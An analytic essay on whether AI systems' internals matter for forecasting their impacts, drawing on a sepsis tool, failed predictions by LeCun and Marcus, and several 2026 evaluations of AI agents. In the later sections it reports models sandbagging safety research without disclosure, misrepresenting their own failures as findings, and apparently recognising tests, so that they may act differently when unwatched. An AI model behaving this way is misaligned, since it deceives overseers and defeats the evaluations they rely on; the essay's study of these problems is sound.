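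Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They object to ending the discussion there, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. The answers would affect how soon patients benefit, whether or not the AI that found the drug understood biology as a person does.

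They also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research, because success might be an early warning that AI will speed up its own development. This is close to Toner's advice because it links a particular ability to a particular consequence. Although they criticised behavioural tests as a basis for defining AGI, using one here is consistent with that criticism, because a test can give useful warning of one development without establishing that a system is generally intelligent.

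## Where internals may still matter to impacts

A hospital choosing between AI systems with equally good test scores might want to know how each one works, even if it doesn't care whether any of them is AGI. It would be using internals to help predict what the systems will do once people rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply mainly to using internals to define AGI.

Defining AGI by internal understanding requires agreement on when a system counts as understanding something, but examining a system's internals can improve forecasts of its impacts without that agreement. Suppose 100 systems pass all of a hospital's tests, but 20 of them rely on a shortcut that will fail on the wards. An engineer examines their internals with an unreliable method that doesn't require a theory of understanding. It flags 15 of the 20 bad systems and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 good ones. If the hospital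 rejects every flagged system, 77 remain and 5 of those are bad, so the share of bad systems falls from 20% to 6.5%.

One argument for ignoring internals is that any internal fact that affects the world must eventually show up in behaviour, so researchers could instead test how systems behave when conditions change. How well this works depends on the kind of impact.

### An alarm that depended on the doctors

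In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that viewing AI as a humanlike intelligence helps people understand its effects on society. But one of their examples, a sepsis prediction tool, depends on a fact about how the tool worked.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, sold a tool that gave each patient a score for their risk of sepsis. Epic had reported that the tool scored a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 76% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the tool on 38,455 hospital stays and found that the figure was 63%. The tool raised alerts in 6,971 of those stays, only about one in eight of which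 involved sepsis, and it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%.

Narayanan and Kapoor blame one of the tool's inputs, which was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records this was an excellent clue, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection. On the ward, the tool was supposed to raise the alarm before a doctor suspected anything, when the clue did not yet exist. (This may not explain the whole drop, since Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently.)

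The Michigan researchers found that the tool performed badly by comparing its scores with what happened to the patients, without needing to look inside it. Epic could have found this flaw earlier with a behavioural test under changed conditions, by deleting the antibiotic prescriptions from its test records and running the tool again.

However, a tester has to know which condition to change. A tool with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs of inputs that might together mislead it, and the world can change in ways that don't correspond to any input. Someone who read the list of inputs and knew why doctors prescribe antibiotics would have thought of the right test at once. Behavioural tests can measure reliability, but knowing a system's internals makes it much easier to choose the tests.

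Richens and Everitt's theorem about changing environments supports both sides. An agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes must have learned the relevant causes. One that has learned only a correlation must therefore do badly under some of those changes, which is a reason to care about internals. But that failure is itself behaviour, and the theorem doesn't show which change will cause it or how often that change will happen in a real hospital.

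### Forecasts of what language models can't do

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, and Gary Marcus have made much bolder predictions based on claims about internals. Both argue that language models lack robust world models and that this will limit what they can do.

In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a language model would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought this was too obvious for anyone to write down. By 2023, GPT-4 could easily answer questions about situations like this.

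In talks that year, LeCun also argued that a long answer will almost certainly go wrong because small errors compound from token to token, as they can over the moves of a long Tower of Hanoi solution. This assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but reasoning models often backtrack after an error. If they couldn't, they would be very unlikely to produce a long proof in which every step passes Lean's checks.

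At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that the current kind of language model had three to five years left, and that within five years nobody in their right mind would use one as the central part of an AI system. Nearly two years later, language models are still central to the leading systems, but the five years have not passed. LeCun still holds his view, and has left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is trying to build AI around learned world models.

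Marcus published an essay in March 2022 called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". That May he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would manage at most two of five tasks by the end of 2029:

- follow the plot of a film
- answer questions about a novel reliably
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of working code, without bugs, from a plain-language description
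- convert mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

The last task looks close because OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture was in Lean within a day, although Marcus asked for arbitrary proofs from the literature. The coding task looked less close in July, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that the best model scored 56% on a benchmark of rebuilding real programs. The benchmark lets AI work alone for weeks, and some of the programs are tens of thousands of lines long.

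In early 2026, Marcus still considered reports of AGI greatly exaggerated, but he sees some recent progress as support for his view. For years he has recommended combining neural networks with symbolic programs, and a language model that runs code or checks its proofs in Lean is such a combination. That is a fair point about how the systems developed, but it makes his 2022 "wall" prediction hard to test. If every success with a tool counts for the hybrid approach, the prediction covers only language models without tools, which few people now use for difficult work.

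Richens and colleagues partly support LeCun and Marcus. Their theorem implies that an agent that can achieve many varied, long-term goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. But the theorem holds regardless of how developers designed or trained the agent, so it gives no reason to think that a language model can't learn one. If a language model succeeds at a wide range of long tasks, the theorem counts against the claim that the language model has no accurate model of its environment.

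A forecaster therefore needs evidence about the world model that doesn't come from the failures being predicted. In the Manhattan taxi experiment, the networks trained on shortest routes scored poorly on consistency tests, which was a sign that they would fail after a detour. Those tests measured behaviour, so the reply that behavioural evidence is enough mostly succeeds for a system that already exists.

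Measuring behaviour can't predict the impacts of systems that nobody has built yet, because there is no behaviour to measure. A forecast about the language models of 2030 has to extrapolate from trends or rely on a theory of what this kind of system can learn. Internals are relevant to such a theory, but the record of the past four years is a reason to give little weight to theories based on causal world models, planning and learning new skills.

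### Learning from experience

Narayanan and Kapoor also base a prediction on internals, in the same essay where they set internals aside. They wrote in AI Snake Oil that the design of o3 "imposes serious limits", even if engineers greatly improved the system. For example, they said it could not learn new skills from experience unless its developers updated its training. They expected the improved system to fail badly at many real-world tasks, partly for other reasons, such as the need to adapt AI to each industry separately.

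This fits the rest of their argument, because they use the internal property as a predictor. It also means that their decision to set aside this kind of definition can't be a general policy of ignoring how systems work.

Epoch AI has since tested learning from experience behaviourally, with EBR-bench, a benchmark in which models repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. When the benchmark launched in July 2026, Epoch AI saw little evidence that models learned from their mistakes, and said that whether they can has large implications for the economy and for safety. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that, within five months, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 became the first models to improve substantially over ten games, by nearly as much as people do.

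Users of these models can't retrain them between games, so the improvement presumably came from information the models carried forward as text. If so, the models still had the internal property that Narayanan and Kapoor identified, but it no longer prevented this kind of learning. A learning curve shows the improvement, which someone tracking only whether the weights changed would have missed.

Ten games still provide much less experience than a year in a job. Over that year, an employee learns which colleague to ask, which figures the finance department will question, and why the last attempt at a project failed. But longer behavioural tests could measure this kind of learning too, so the reply succeeds here.

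### Work without an answer key

Many economically important tasks are hard to test because they have no single right answer. Epoch AI has tried to address this by giving models tasks its own staff do and grading the results as it would an employee's.

According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the October round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

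Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the requirements does not put a model 65% of the way to automation, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all ten in 1.3% of attempts. At 90% per requirement, it would succeed in 35% of attempts, and at 99%, in 90%. A steady improvement in quality could therefore have little economic effect for a long time and then a large one. This has already happened with basic chart-making, which Epoch AI dropped from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

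Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees in the November round. The two models in the title lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, with roughly equal scores. But on the hand-graded work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead. This difference showed up in a more realistic test of behaviour, without any examination of internals.

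In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used an even more open-ended test. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave the main research questions to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

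The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' early hypotheses also impressed the reviewers and resembled the reviewers' own. But the agents gave up on these ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

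The agents had plenty of feedback, so an inability to learn from experience may not explain these results. AI reviewers had raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewing process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to rethink their methods. They had also spent less than half of their budget for running the model.

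Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, showed poor judgement or were stuck on an early idea. The cause matters for forecasting, because some problems may disappear with a better harness and others may need new research. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the original harness is probably not the main cause.

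Researchers could narrow down the cause further without looking inside the model. For example, they could give an agent the reviewers' criticisms in order of importance. If the agent then fixed the worst problem first, its difficulty was in setting priorities, but if it added another caveat, the cause was something else. Examining the model's internals might be a quicker way to find out, but nobody has yet shown that it is.

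The evidence is limited because there were only two papers and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, acknowledge in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their well-known position on whether AI will rapidly improve itself could have influenced the research. They recruited collaborators who did not all share their views and released the reviews so that others could judge.

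A lot depends on how long these weaknesses last. AI as Normal Technology points out that even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts of research that AI can do may have little effect overall. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *k*)

times faster. With half the work sped up a hundredfold, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. With 99% of it sped up, research goes about 50 times as fast. Repeating the evaluation on new models, as the team plans to do, would help to estimate *p*, but it can't reveal in advance when *p* will rise.

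### Behaviour outside the test

The behavioural reply is weaker for safety, because a system might behave differently outside a test. Kirgis and colleagues read through their agents' logs and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. This is reassuring, but the researchers had told the agents about the evaluation, partly because capable models are increasingly likely to detect one anyway.

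Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If an agent misrepresented its results in one project out of 1,000, a test of five projects would probably include no misrepresentation (0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995). More tests would help catch behaviour that occurs at random, but not behaviour that occurs only when a model concludes that nobody is checking.

Good work on one kind of task also doesn't guarantee good work on another. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it.

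Researchers can still learn a lot from behaviour by giving a model the same task with different stated purposes, making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, and monitoring what the model does for real users. But before they release a system, they can't observe how it will act in a real situation with much higher stakes. If the system can tell a test from such a situation, they can't change the condition that matters most, which is whether the situation is real. Evidence from internals is particularly valuable in this case. For instance, researchers who examined Claude Opus 4.6 found signs that it believed it was being tested when it had not said so.

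Richens and colleagues' theorem is also less useful for assessing safety than competence. They point out that someone who knows an agent's choices and either its goal or its world model can infer the other. If both the goal and the world model are unknown, the choices can mislead. Suppose the robot that has to bet on how often a door opens secretly wants to avoid the right-hand side of the room. It may step left whatever the odds, and a researcher who assumes it is trying to win would conclude that it has wrong beliefs about the door. Similarly, a model that deliberately does poor work may look merely incapable.

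Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit the damage an AI system can do, whatever goes on inside it. In AI Snake Oil they argue that people can choose not to let AI act without human oversight, that businesses have strong reasons to insist on it, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons. In their more recent essay, Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) as only one of many defences, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

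This is a good reason not to make safety depend on reading a model's internals. A laboratory that requires a person to approve every order of dangerous chemicals is safer whatever goals its AI system has. But limits on power work best against actions that people can see and block. A model that quietly does bad research stays within its permissions, so the human overseer has to recognise that the research is bad. The safety objection therefore still holds, in a limited form. Internals are worth examining alongside behaviour, especially when a model might detect that it is being tested, but this doesn't make them a good definition of AGI.

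### Harm to the systems themselves

If an AI system could suffer, how people treated it would matter morally, even if the system had no effect on the economy. Many philosophers think this kind of moral status depends on consciousness or the capacity for feelings, which are facts about what goes on inside a system. Others put more weight on having goals or on relationships with people.

Researchers rely heavily on how animals behave when conditions change. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to leave a kind of shell they liked less, so they seemed to weigh the shock against the value of the shell. This is some evidence of pain, because a simple reflex would probably not depend on the kind of shell.

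The same evidence is much weaker in a language model. In 2024, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues told several models to win as many points as possible in a game, but added that some choices would cause them pain. Some models gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough. Their training text contains many descriptions of people avoiding pain, so they could have produced this behavior without feeling anything. More varied tests wouldn't necessarily help, because people have written about how they behave in most of those situations too.

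Some researchers have turned to internals for this reason. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed the features a conscious system would have under each of several leading scientific theories of consciousness. Most of these features concern how a system processes information, such as whether many specialised processes share one limited workspace. But the list depends on the theories being right, and they contradict one another. Some philosophers also doubt that any computer program could be conscious. So examining internals is no more certain to settle the question than testing behaviour, though it avoids the problem of imitation.

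Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that moral status is outside their subject, since they study AI's effects on the world. But AI systems are part of that world. If chickens can suffer, an account of factory farming that covers food prices and pollution but not the chickens leaves out one of its main effects. Whether accounts of AI's impact leave out something similar depends on facts about internals that nobody yet knows how to establish.
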